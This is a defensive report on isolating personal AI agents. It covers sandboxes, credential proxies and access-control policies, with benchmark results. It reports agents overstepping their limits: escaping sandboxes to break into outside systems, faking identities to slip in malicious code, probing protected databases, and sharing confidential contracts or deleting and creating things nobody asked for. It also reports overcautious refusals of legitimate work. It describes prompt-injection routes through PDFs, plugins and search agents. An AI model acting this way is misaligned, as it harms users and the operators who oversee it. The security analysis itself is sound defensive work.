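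The assistant also needs a PDF reader, which the basic image doesn't include. It can't install anything without a network, so the operator has to build an image with the reader in advance. For the email, the operator can permit a mail tool that runs outside the container and sends only to the operator's own address, so the container can stay offline.

With these changes, the assistant can finish the job, and the attacker's command can't access the key or a network. But a hidden instruction could still make the assistant delete or rename everything in the downloads folder.

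## Where should the isolation boundary be drawn?

In the locked configuration, the sandbox surrounds only the assistant's tools. The gateway runs outside the sandbox, on the host, and holds the credentials for the connected accounts. An operator could instead put the whole assistant in one sandbox, give each agent its own sandbox, or move everything to a separate machine. The operator could also give the model no rights and let a separate program decide which of the model's proposed actions to carry out.

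These placements differ in what an attacker can reach after taking over part of the assistant. Prompt injection lets the attacker choose the model's tool calls, though the surrounding software still checks them. A PDF that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader runs the attacker's code wherever that tool runs. If the assistant has a shell, a hijacked model can do the same by requesting a command. Plugins add code to the gateway, so an attacker can get code into it by publishing a malicious plugin or tampering with an update. The gateway can also have its own flaws, like those in OpenClaw's security advisories.

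| Boundary | Model taken over | Tool taken over | Plugin taken over | Gateway taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the tools, with the gateway on the host | The sandbox, plus whatever tools outside it can do | The sandbox | The gateway's credentials and everything its account can reach on the host | The same as for a plugin |
| Around the whole assistant | Everything in the box, including credentials | The same | The same | The same |
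| Around each agent | That agent's files and the accounts it may use | The same | One agent, or every agent if the plugin runs in the gateway | Every agent and its accounts, and the host if the gateway runs there |
| Around a dedicated machine | The machine and the accounts signed in on it | The same | The same | The same |
| Between the model and a program that holds the rights | Any action the program's rules allow | The rights the program gives that tool | Every right the program holds, if the plugin runs inside it | Every right the program holds |

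The table assumes that the boundary holds and that the operator has made no exceptions to it. Where one box or machine contains everything, the table also assumes that commands run there without another sandbox.

### Around the tools

OpenClaw's own sandbox uses the first arrangement in the table. The gateway's folder on the host contains the WhatsApp login, the model provider keys, the list of approved senders and session transcripts. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to assume that anything in this folder may be secret. A sandboxed command can't open the folder, but a hijacked model can still use tools that run in the gateway, such as the one that sends chat messages.

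A malicious plugin can open the folder even if every session runs in a sandbox. The operating system enforces permissions on processes, or running programs, and all the code in one process shares the same memory and rights. OpenClaw loads plugins into the gateway's process. Its sandbox applies only to tool calls the gateway hands to the container, and a plugin's own code doesn't have to go through that step. The plugin can read the gateway's files, open network connections and start programs on the host under the gateway's account.

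The developers accept this and tell operators to treat plugins as trusted code. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) lists an advisory that makes the same point about plugins that run commands. OpenClaw scans plugins for dangerous code before installing them and, by default, blocks any with critical findings. The developers also advise operators to list the plugins they permit, install exact versions and inspect the code. These checks happen before the plugin runs, so malicious code that gets past them has the gateway's full rights.

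Other software faces the same problem when it loads code from elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the usual solution is to add another boundary between the main program and the loaded code. Browsers, for example, limit what a script from another site can do to the page that loads it. OpenClaw's sandbox provides no such boundary between the gateway and its plugins.

### Around the whole assistant

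An operator can confine plugins by running the gateway inside the container too. A malicious plugin then has access to the container's files instead of the operator's home folder. In Docker's example, all of OpenClaw runs in a Docker sandbox and a proxy controls network access. The model runs on the operator's own computer, so there is no model provider's key to steal. A United Nations University centre also runs OpenClaw in a hardened container and gives every user a workspace, according to UNU's *From laptop to organization*.

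Combining a container around OpenClaw's gateway with a Docker sandbox around its tools can leave the host exposed, although OpenClaw's developers describe the two as complementary. OpenClaw starts its Docker sandboxes through the Docker socket, so a gateway inside a container needs access to that socket. Anyone who controls the socket effectively controls the host, so the gateway could still take over the machine despite the two layers of containers. A small virtual machine with its own Docker daemon avoids this, because its socket controls only the virtual machine.

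A single box also keeps the credentials for every account next to the commands the model runs. Suppose the operator has connected a personal mailbox, a work Slack account and a family WhatsApp group. If instructions planted in a link shared with the family hijack the assistant, it can use all three accounts without leaving the box.

### A container for each agent

Gavriel Cohen, a software developer, built NanoClaw in response to this problem. He had been using OpenClaw as a sales manager for his marketing agency. In Software Engineering Daily's interview *NanoClaw* (2026), he recalls finding that OpenClaw had saved every message from all his WhatsApp groups in plain text, although he had added it to only one group.

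In *Don't trust AI agents* (2026), Cohen argues that operators should treat an agent as "untrusted and potentially malicious", whatever they think is likely to cause trouble. He thinks better permission checks inside the assistant aren't enough, because a compromised agent can find ways around them. He gives each agent its own container, files and history, and keeps credentials outside the container. If a personal assistant follows a malicious instruction, it still can't read the work agent's data.

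Cohen has a commercial interest in this argument. His company, NanoCo, which has raised $12 million, sets up and manages agents for businesses. Docker, which promotes NanoClaw with him, makes the sandboxes NanoClaw can run in. OpenClaw's developers are also defending their own defaults. Torsten Volk of Omdia, an outside analyst, told TechTarget that OpenClaw began as one person's proof of concept, built for functionality and ease of use rather than security.

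NanoClaw's host process does the gateway's job of receiving and routing messages. It writes each incoming message to a small database that serves as the agent's inbox. A loop inside the agent's container checks the inbox and passes new messages to the agent, which by default runs on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around Claude Code. The loop writes the reply to a second database, the outbox, and the host process delivers it. The agent never connects to WhatsApp itself, because that connection would give it access to every chat on the account. The host process also lets each agent contact only the people and agents on an approved list.

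Agents can hand files to each other through the host process, which collects them only from one fixed location. If an agent could name any location, it could ask the host process to fetch a file the agent isn't allowed to read. That would be the same flaw as in Hardy's compiler, which wrote to the billing file because a customer had named it.

In *NanoClaw V2* (2026), Cohen prefers to let the agent work freely in its container and check what leaves it, rather than judge each command inside. He gives the example of an agent deleting a folder called "project", which looks destructive but is only tidying up if the agent created the folder a moment earlier. This approach doesn't protect the operator's own files if they are in the mounted folder.

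### How far Cohen's case holds

Some of Cohen's claims about both products go too far. He says that OpenClaw's agents all share one container even with its sandbox on, so each can see the others' credentials and histories. But OpenClaw gives each agent a separate container by default and offers a shared one as an option. OpenClaw's *Agent sandbox* lists the same default. Cohen wrote in February 2026 and may have been describing an earlier version. His objection does apply to a single container around the whole assistant, which holds all the connected accounts.

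He also says nothing an agent does can persist after its container is gone, because NanoClaw's own code is read-only. But the agent's mounted folder does persist, and NanoClaw encourages the agent to keep notes there and update its standing instructions. A hijacked agent could therefore write the attacker's instructions into its notes and read them again in the next session.

Cohen compares NanoClaw's roughly 3,000 lines of code with OpenClaw's 400,000 and says a competent developer could review NanoClaw in an afternoon. The count leaves out the Agent SDK, which NanoClaw relies on heavily, but the SDK runs inside the agent's container, where a flaw can do less harm. The host process most needs review, because anyone who controls it can reach every agent.

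NanoClaw's add-ons don't remove the plugin problem either. An operator adds a feature by having a coding agent change NanoClaw's source code. If the change affects the host process, malicious code in it has the same reach as a malicious OpenClaw plugin. The operator can read the changes first, and is protected by having less code to read.

The two partners describe their joint product differently. Docker (2026) says that each NanoClaw agent has a dedicated microVM. Cohen's *Run NanoClaw in Docker Sandboxes with One Command* (2026), published the same day, describes separate containers inside one microVM. Under Cohen's description, an agent that exploits a kernel flaw could reach the other agents but would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. Under Docker's description, it would have to break out of its virtual machine to reach the other agents too.

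Separate containers also use memory and processing power. Cohen reports that a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory ran about 200 agent containers at once, while one with two processors and 8 GB can run eight to ten. NanoClaw saves resources by stopping a container after 30 minutes of inactivity. A household with three agents is unlikely to notice the extra load.

### Continuity as part of the product

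OpenClaw's developers route all direct messages to one session by default so that the assistant "has continuity across devices and channels". An operator can ask about an invoice on WhatsApp and continue on a laptop without explaining it again. If the assistant were split into a work agent and a personal agent, neither would know about an invoice that the other had handled.

That is a real drawback, but operators can avoid much of it. In NanoClaw, the same agent can serve a Slack channel and a WhatsApp group, so a user can change devices without changing agents. OpenClaw can separate direct messages by sender and then link one person's accounts on different services. Its command-line setup now separates direct messages by sender and channel unless the operator has chosen otherwise. An operator can therefore keep continuity for one person without sharing that person's conversations with everybody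 else.

Separate work and personal agents are less useful when one person's work and private life overlap. A freelancer whose invoices arrive in a personal mailbox gains little from a work agent that can't read it. Giving the agent access solves this, but then an attacker who hijacks the agent can read private mail too. Separate agents are worth the trouble mainly when their tasks rarely need the same data.

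### A machine with its own accounts

A dedicated machine keeps the operator's laptop out of reach even if an attacker takes over the gateway, but it protects much less if the operator signs in to their usual accounts on it. Cohen ran OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac mini, where it could still access his Chrome profile and social media accounts, according to *What if the answer to AI agent security isn't better patches*, which retells an interview from The Register.

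The separate accounts therefore matter at least as much as the hardware. For the invoice request, the assistant could have its own mailbox, and the operator could forward invoices to it. An attacker who took over the whole machine could read the forwarded invoices and send mail from the assistant's address, but couldn't read the operator's mail. The assistant would also become a separate principal in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, so the mail provider's logs would show whether it or the operator had sent a message. OpenClaw's developers similarly suggest giving the assistant its own phone number.

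Pairing a Mac with a gateway on a dedicated machine can undo the separation between them. If the operator connects the Mac as a node, the gateway can run commands on it, subject to the Mac's own approval settings. An attacker who takes over the gateway could then reach the computer the operator was trying to protect.

### Credential proxies

The remaining option is to draw the boundary between the model, which proposes an action, and a separate program, which holds the rights to carry it out. That program should be ordinary deterministic software. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

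A credential proxy is a simple program of this kind. NanoClaw places one, which Cohen calls a vault, next to each agent's container. If an agent needs to read the operator's mail, the exchange works as follows:

1. The agent sends the mail service a request to list new messages, without a password or access token.
2. The request leaves the container through the proxy. If the agent has encrypted it, the proxy has to decrypt it to see what the agent is asking for.
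3. The proxy checks the request against the operator's rules. For example, it might allow reading but hold any request to send or delete mail until a person approves it.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy adds the access token and forwards the request to the mail service over its own encrypted connection.
5. The service accepts the token and returns the messages. The proxy passes them to the agent, which never receives the token.

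Because the token is kept outside the agent's container, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the token and use it later from another computer. If the operator discovers an attack, they can end the agent's access to the mailbox by changing the proxy's rules.

Until then, the agent can misuse the access. The proxy adds a valid token to every request its rules allow, whether the operator or a poisoned PDF prompted it. If reading is unrestricted, the attacker can have the agent read years of mail, including any password-reset links, and then look for a permitted way to send the contents out. Cohen acknowledges that a vault is safe against injection only in combination with approvals, because the vault authorises the use of a credential but a person has to authorise what is done with it.

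NanoCo applies the same idea to code contributions. An agent reviews a proposed change and drafts a GitHub command, but holds no GitHub credentials. The command appears in the team's Slack channel, and if a team member approves it, separate software runs it with that person's credentials, so GitHub's records show who is accountable for the decision.

### Separating the reader from the actor

A proxy limits what the agent can do after reading a hostile document. An operator can also keep the document away from the privileged agent. OpenClaw's developers suggest doing this with a reader agent, which summarises documents for a second agent, the actor, that can send mail.

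An attacker can still try to influence what the reader passes on. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with CaMeL, a research system in which a privileged model plans all the tool calls from the user's request alone and a quarantined model processes outside text. In a simulated smart home, the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID. CaMeL followed its plan and read the message, but it gave access to the attacker instead of the daughter.

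Separation is therefore more reliable at stopping hostile text from adding a new action than at stopping it from changing the details of a planned one. The operator can reduce the remaining risk by restricting what the reader may return. For invoices, ordinary software could accept only a supplier's name from a known list, a date and an amount. The accountant's address should come from the operator's settings, so no PDF can change it. An assistant that answers unpredictable letters can't work with such a narrow form and needs to pass on free text.

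Cohen recommends a related split between a permanent research agent, which has internet access but no sensitive data, and a permanent action agent, which has sensitive data but no internet access. He builds on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Cohen broadens the last element to include any sensitive action, because an injected instruction to delete a database does harm even if no data leaves the system. In his design, a person approves the question sent to the research agent and the answer it returns. The software also limits the answer's length and removes common injection patterns.

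NanoClaw may not yet enforce the whole design. Cohen announced approval-gated communication between agents in April 2026, but in the interview published in July, he says such a gate is still missing. Without one, an agent that reads hostile web pages can send its conclusions straight to an agent with greater rights.

Ji and colleagues built a web search agent with hidden instructions and installed it alongside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it asked the lock agent to open the front door, and the lock agent did. The attack also worked when they planted the instruction in search results read by a search agent that had no hidden instructions. Separate containers wouldn't have prevented either attack, because the lock agent used only rights it was supposed to have.

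### Rules about where information came from

A program that holds the rights can make better decisions if it knows what led to a request. Simple privilege policies check each tool call on its own. A rule can inspect the call's arguments, for example to allow email only to a certain domain. Ji and colleagues place Progent, a system for programming such policies, in this group and argue that most such systems miss attacks that develop over several messages or pass through several agents.

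Their own system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply to every agent and none can waive them. It labels each tool by what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. SEAgent also records which tools and agents pass information to which others during each request. One rule blocks a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside content came earlier in the chain. Another blocks untrusted agents from using sensitive tools, even through a trusted agent, which covers the attack on the front door.

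On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an undefended agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT, and 0% against SEAgent. IsolateGPT isolates tools and gives each its own model. Ji and colleagues did not test Progent in this comparison.

They measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, in two tests. One merged each conversation into a single request. The other kept the conversation and used SEAgent's memory component, which selects the earlier messages relevant to the new one. The table shows the share of correct tool calls.

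| Tools needed | Single request, undefended | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, undefended | Conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

The researchers see no noticeable loss of usefulness in the conversation test, where the overall average fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, but the score on tasks that need two tools fell by 24 percentage points. False denials were rare in the single-request test. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. IsolateGPT lost far more usefulness, with only 37.3% correct on tasks that need two tools.

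The zero on AgentDojo needs careful interpretation because SEAgent blocks certain sequences of actions whether or not anything in them is hostile. API-Bank doesn't measure how often AgentDojo's legitimate tasks need those sequences, and the invoice request could easily need one. Another SEAgent rule blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data, so the assistant couldn't send invoices to the accountant if the operator had given them that label.

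The rules also depend on somebody assigning the correct labels. The rule about outside content applies to tools that fetch material from elsewhere. A tool that reads the downloads folder works on local files, so the rule wouldn't cover the hostile PDF, even though a stranger wrote it. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it to. These assumptions exclude malicious plugins and most of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

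A shell is especially hard to label because it can read a file, delete a folder or contact a server, while SEAgent gives each tool one fixed set of labels. If the operator labels the shell as highly sensitive, the assistant can't run even a harmless command after opening a web page. A less sensitive label would let destructive commands through. Rules could inspect the text of each command instead, but they would be as easy to evade as other command filters. Policies like SEAgent's suit an assistant with many narrow tools, such as one that moves files within the downloads folder and one that drafts emails to the accountant.

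## How much damage does isolation prevent, and what does it cost in usefulness?

To measure what isolation achieves, Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, ran the same actions with and without a boundary for an agent that runs commands on Windows, and counted how much legitimate work the boundary blocked. The experiment begins after the model has proposed an action, so it tests how the surrounding software handles a harmful command, regardless of why the model proposed it.

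### A policy gate with a sandbox behind it

Jing's system divides the work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action, either as a shell command or as a structured record of the operation, the full file paths and the arguments.
- The policy gate applies 17 fixed rules and then allows the action, denies it or asks a person.
- The executor runs approved actions. It first checks that the file it is about to run is byte for byte the one the gate approved, and that nobody has used the approval before.
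- The auditor regularly reviews a log of decisions and executions.

The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Jing added both of the executor's checks after tests exposed gaps. Before then, an agent could reuse an old approval, or get approval for a harmless script, change the script and then run it. Two of seven attempts to run a changed script deleted a test file. Jing also fixed the log, which had lost 31% of the entries when eight programs wrote to it at once.

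The benchmark has 313 cases. 54 are legitimate tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations, and 122 are dangerous commands in disguise, for example with an unusual spelling of a file path. Another 31 tamper with an approval or reuse one, and 32 break part of the system to test whether it then refuses to act. Five of the disguised commands can't run, so the main results cover the other 117.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks denied |
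|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two rows differ only in the sandbox. The gate had already stopped most of the attacks, and the sandbox cut the number still permitted from 36 to 9. The sandbox caught many commands that a text rule misses, because the operating system checks which file a program opens, however the command spells the file's name.

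Jing counts an action as permitted if the gate would have asked a person, assuming that an agent may end up answering its own request. A careful person answering those requests would lower these rates. But the 7.7% covers only the disguised attacks. Jing's "false allow" rate fell only from 29.7% to 23.0% when the sandbox was added. Those percentages match 22 and 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations, so the sandbox seems to have helped much less with these.

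Jing also gave three models 150 of the cases and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Jing again counted asking a person as permitting the attack, so these figures understate the protection a model provides when somebody is there to answer.

### What happened when the commands really ran

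The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. The sandbox and its approval step refused 61 of those 66, and the other five (7.6%) ran and had an effect.

The two rates are almost identical, but they describe different attacks. The simulation also predicted five successes among the 94 commands, but none of them was among the five that occurred, so the matching totals are weak support for the simulation. The real test is also small. If the 66 commands were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%.

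Three of the five successful commands deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows deletion. A fourth result was unclear because the agent had created files of its own. The fifth command deleted a test file outside the workspace, on another drive, without an error message. The sandbox blocked writing outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. Jing's simulation was based on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks one also blocks the other, and an operator who tested only writing would probably have assumed the same.

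The strongest evidence comes from running the same commands with the sandbox on and off. In 45 of 88 valid pairs, the command was refused with the sandbox on but ran with it off. The other 43 pairs gave the same outcome both times. Switching the sandbox off also removed an approval step that refuses requests when no person is available, so the sandbox may not have caused all 45 refusals, but that step accounted for only four of the 61 refusals in the earlier run. In a first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached Jing's live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

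Jing, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, designed the system, the attacks and the scoring. The paper is a preprint, and all the tests ran on one Windows computer. However, Jing reports several unflattering results and publishes the case-by-case data. The count of 45 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance, and is good evidence that a sandbox stops many commands that would otherwise do harm. The exact percentages depend on Jing's choice of attacks and are weak evidence about OpenClaw in a container on Linux.

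### Weighing blocked tasks against prevented attacks

The sandbox blocked six of the 54 legitimate tasks, and the gate blocked none. The simulation had blocked 11, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. Jing traces the six denials to mismatched rules. The gate allowed work in the workspace and the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Aligning these rules would probably remove some of the denials without weakening the protection much.

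False denials and prevented attacks can't be compared directly, because every legitimate request risks a false denial, while the sandbox prevents damage only when a harmful command reaches it. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 legitimate requests and proposes ten harmful commands. At Jing's rates, adding the sandbox to the gate would block about 111 of the legitimate requests and stop about 2.3 of the harmful commands. The sandbox would be worth adding if a successful harmful command did more than about 48 times as much harm as a blocked request.

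A stolen server key easily does that much damage, but a misfiled invoice doesn't. The calculation also overstates how much usefulness is lost to the sandbox, because an operator who keeps running into the same refusal will usually change the setting that causes it.

### Harm inside an intact sandbox

Jing's benchmark consists of commands that act on a computer, but much of a personal assistant's work happens in online accounts. Li and colleagues found a good deal of harm there, even though no assistant broke out of its sandbox. They ran 7,224 ClawsBench trials with six models and four harnesses, all in cloud sandboxes. Of the 44 tasks, 20 measure whether the assistant gets ordinary work done and 24 test whether it can be tempted into doing something harmful. Software compares the simulated accounts before and after each trial, so an assistant can't improve its score by claiming success.

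With the full set of added instructions, assistants completed 39% to 64% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of safety trials. On OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks (63%) but acted unsafely in 23% of safety trials. GPT-5.4 completed 53% and acted unsafely in 7%, partly because it refused work it should have done. In 39 runs, it gave up after a warning that the simulated service had authentication switched off.

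Without the added instructions, no model on OpenClaw completed more than 8% of the tasks or acted unsafely in more than 4% of the safety trials. The assistants caused little harm because they got little done. A sandbox that blocked almost everything would look just as safe in a test that counted only harm.

Some assistants tried to bypass the simulated services and read the databases behind them. They ran under a separate account that had no permission to open those files, so the attempts failed and the assistants went back to the permitted interface. Li and colleagues call these attempts opportunistic because the assistants usually went on to complete their tasks.

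The harm came through access the assistants were supposed to have. Running on Gemini CLI with guides to the services, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared confidential contracts in all ten trials of one task. When asked for a one-time inbox cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent mail filters. GLM-5 removed a protected colleague from a Slack channel without checking whether that person was on leave. Tasks that involved several services had lower success rates and more unsafe actions than tasks that involved one, although they may also have been harder in other ways.

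Li and colleagues varied two additions to the agents' instructions, guides to the services and a set of general rules that includes safety rules. With the full instructions, OpenClaw had a lower rate of unsafe actions than Gemini CLI, which might suggest that stricter software prevents this kind of harm, but the results under other instructions are less clear.

| Instructions given to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Success, OpenClaw | Success, Gemini CLI | Unsafe, OpenClaw | Unsafe, Gemini CLI |
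|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| General rules only | 26% | 27% | 17% | 13% |
| Service guides only | 22% | 26% | 18% | 48% |
| Both | 39% | 41% | 23% | 33% |

The gap is large only when the model has the guides without the rules. With the rules alone, OpenClaw did slightly worse. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's safety checker, which lets commands through when it fails to start. That may explain part of the gap, but not why it disappears in one condition. Claude Code and Codex came within three percentage points of OpenClaw when they ran the same models with full instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary sandboxing systematically, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

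### Privilege that defences leave open

Counting successful attacks can miss a permission that no attack happened to use. Ajar, whose weights for unneeded actions appeared earlier, looks for such permissions directly. In one task from the AgentDojo benchmark, a user asks an agent to raise a rent payment after a notice from the landlord. The agent needs to change the amount of one standing order, but not to redirect another to a stranger's account. Both actions use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name can't allow one and refuse the other.

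Sharma and colleagues generated 3,551 possible tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks and asked each defence which calls it would allow. They then calculated its leakage:

leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls it allows ÷ total weight of all the unneeded calls offered

Suppose a defence faces four unneeded calls in Ajar, with weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, for a total of 40. If it allows only the two mildest calls, its leakage is 4/40, or 10%, whereas allowing only the worst call gives a leakage of 27/40, or 67.5%.

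The researchers tested Progent, CaMeL and three other defences. In AC4A, a model writes access rules for each task. In Permission Assistant, a model predicts whether the user would permit a call. In Claude Code's Auto mode, a model reviews each call in the user's place. The researchers also ran the 97 tasks with and without each defence. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made the defence's decisions.

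| Defence | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, but Progent did not reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points. The reduction was 46 points when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote AC4A's rules. A defence can also reduce leakage by refusing legitimate work. CaMeL refused 41.5% of the calls it should have allowed, compared with 8.8% for Permission Assistant.

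For comparison, Sharma and colleagues calculated the leakage of a list that permits exactly the tools each task needs but doesn't restrict how the agent uses them. It was 35.5%, worse than all five defences. OpenClaw's tool policy also checks only tool names, and operators don't normally rewrite it for every request, so it would probably permit more than this list does. A list written from the correct answers, with the exact arguments, had only 0.2% leakage. Very tight permissions are compatible with useful work as long as somebody knows in advance what the task requires.

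These scores are less precise than they look. The uncertainty ranges of the first four defences overlap, and the scores change from run to run because a model makes the decisions. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. The clearer results are that Auto mode left more open than the others and that a defence's leakage doesn't predict how much it reduces task completion.

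All five check tool calls, and none is an operating-system sandbox. The calls they check include transfers and emails, which a container can't check because they take place in accounts on other companies' servers. An operator who wants to limit both kinds of damage needs a sandbox for the shell and rules like these for the accounts.

### When the sandbox itself fails

A sandbox can have flaws of its own. Of OpenClaw's 470 advisories, 39 concerned the container boundary. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could identify and exploit known weaknesses in containers (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the sandbox of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a column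 in SC Media recounts.

According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, the models in the benchmark discovered no new flaws and failed the hardest scenarios. DIGIT reports that those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers have since released much more capable models, so the results are a poor guide to the upper limit of what current models can do. The results still give operators a reason to fix known configuration errors first, since even older models could exploit them.

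### What a sound sandbox still permits

A sandbox that works as intended doesn't stop the assistant from misusing the access the operator has allowed. If the assistant may send email, it can send the accountant the wrong invoice, or a hundred invoices. In either case, the sandbox allows the tool call and the mail provider accepts the login.

Permitted network access carries a similar risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used that access against real systems. They didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

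Engadget reports that AISI found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created several false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI had disabled some safeguards and set the agents a difficult hacking problem, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an assistant would behave this way during routine work such as sorting invoices. The incident still shows how much an agent can do with an ordinary internet connection. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run.

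A sandbox can restrict who receives the assistant's messages but can't check whether they are true, so messages can do harm even if the assistant can write only to its operator. Suppose the hostile PDF makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the operator then pays the attacker. No file or network rule would have prevented the payment. Some of AISI's agents likewise sent people messages meant to persuade them to run malicious code.

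A sandbox can also fail if software outside it trusts what the assistant produces. Ziv Karliner, who heads Pillar Security and has a product to sell, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven cases in which coding tools' sandboxes were defeated this way. Outside coding, if accounting software automatically imports a spreadsheet that the assistant wrote in its sandbox, a false bank account number in the spreadsheet can lead to a real payment. Karliner recommends letting an agent that reconciles invoices read records and suggest corrections freely, but requiring separate authorisation for it to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment.

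### Work that depends on the operator's own devices

The reduction in completed tasks varies widely between designs, from almost none with YoloFS on simple file operations to 35 percentage points or more with AC4A. The size of the reduction depends on how well the restrictions fit the work.

None of these experiments measures what users lose when an assistant can't use their own devices or the websites where they are already signed in. ClawsBench has no browser, AgentDojo's accounts are simulated, and Jing's tasks consist of working with files and running commands.

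Many invoices are available only on a supplier's website. An assistant on the host can download them through the operator's browser, which is already signed in, but a new browser in a container gets the login page. The operator can sign in there, perhaps with a code from a phone, and again whenever the session expires. The assistant can then download the invoices, but an attacker who hijacks it can use the account too. A separate account with fewer rights would be safer, though many consumer services don't offer one.

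Isolation also limits which programs and devices the assistant can use. A Docker container on a Mac runs Linux, so the assistant can't operate Mac programs such as Messages from inside it. It also can't use a scanner, camera or microphone unless the operator makes the device available to the container. An operator who wants the assistant to process paper invoices could have the scanner save them to a shared folder, where the assistant can read them without access to the scanner. There is no similarly easy substitute for controlling a program on the operator's own screen.

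### Set-up, mistakes and adoption

A sandbox also takes work to configure, as it did for the invoice request. Once it works, it can save some effort because commands run inside it may need fewer approval prompts. But a new kind of request often requires another configuration change, and someone in a hurry may share the whole home folder instead.

Eykholt and colleagues studied OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 and found that its permissions are easy to get wrong. Rules can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and a complicated order of precedence determines which one takes effect. An automatic audit can catch a setting that is dangerous in itself, but not a valid setting that does something the operator didn't intend.

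Professional developers make such mistakes too. Eykholt and colleagues did penetration tests on two commercial products and found that both ran agents in containers with little isolation. The GitHub assistant's container could connect to outside servers and open cloud storage that held copies of other projects. The other product, a platform for building chatbots, didn't restrict outgoing connections either, and its containers kept data between uses, so one user might have been able to read another's files. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded the platform as a place for experiments.

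Eykholt and colleagues conclude that researchers should supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that developers can add with little specialist knowledge. This would reduce mistakes in the sandbox itself, but operators would still have to decide which folders and accounts to share with it.

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so it protects only the users who turn it on. Cohen, the developer of the competing NanoClaw, claims that most OpenClaw users never do. That is plausible, since the sandbox is optional and takes effort to set up, but a competitor's claim is weaker evidence than a survey or usage data would be.

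When a developer chooses a default sandbox, the share of operators who will use it matters as much as the share of harmful commands it stops. Suppose a strict sandbox stops half of harmful commands, but only 20% of operators turn it on. If all operators face the same risk, it stops 10% of harmful commands overall. A looser sandbox that stops only 30%, but is on by default and left on by 90% of operators, would stop 27%.

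## Can approval prompts and automatic reviewers replace isolation?

An operator who leaves the sandbox off can still have each action checked before it runs. A person can approve it, software can compare it with a list of permitted commands, or a second model can review it. These checks control only whether a command starts. The assistant is still on the host, so a harmful command that passes the check runs with all the rights of the assistant's account.

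| Control | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The command's text, any explanation the assistant adds, and what the person remembers asking for |
| Command allowlist | The command's text and rules that somebody wrote earlier |
| Model reviewer | The command's text and whatever part of the conversation the software passes on |

### What a command's text leaves out

Suppose the assistant asks to run "python3 tidy.py" on the downloads folder. The prompt shows the same line whether the script sorts the invoices by supplier or deletes every file older than a month. The operator could read the script, but few people would do that for every request.

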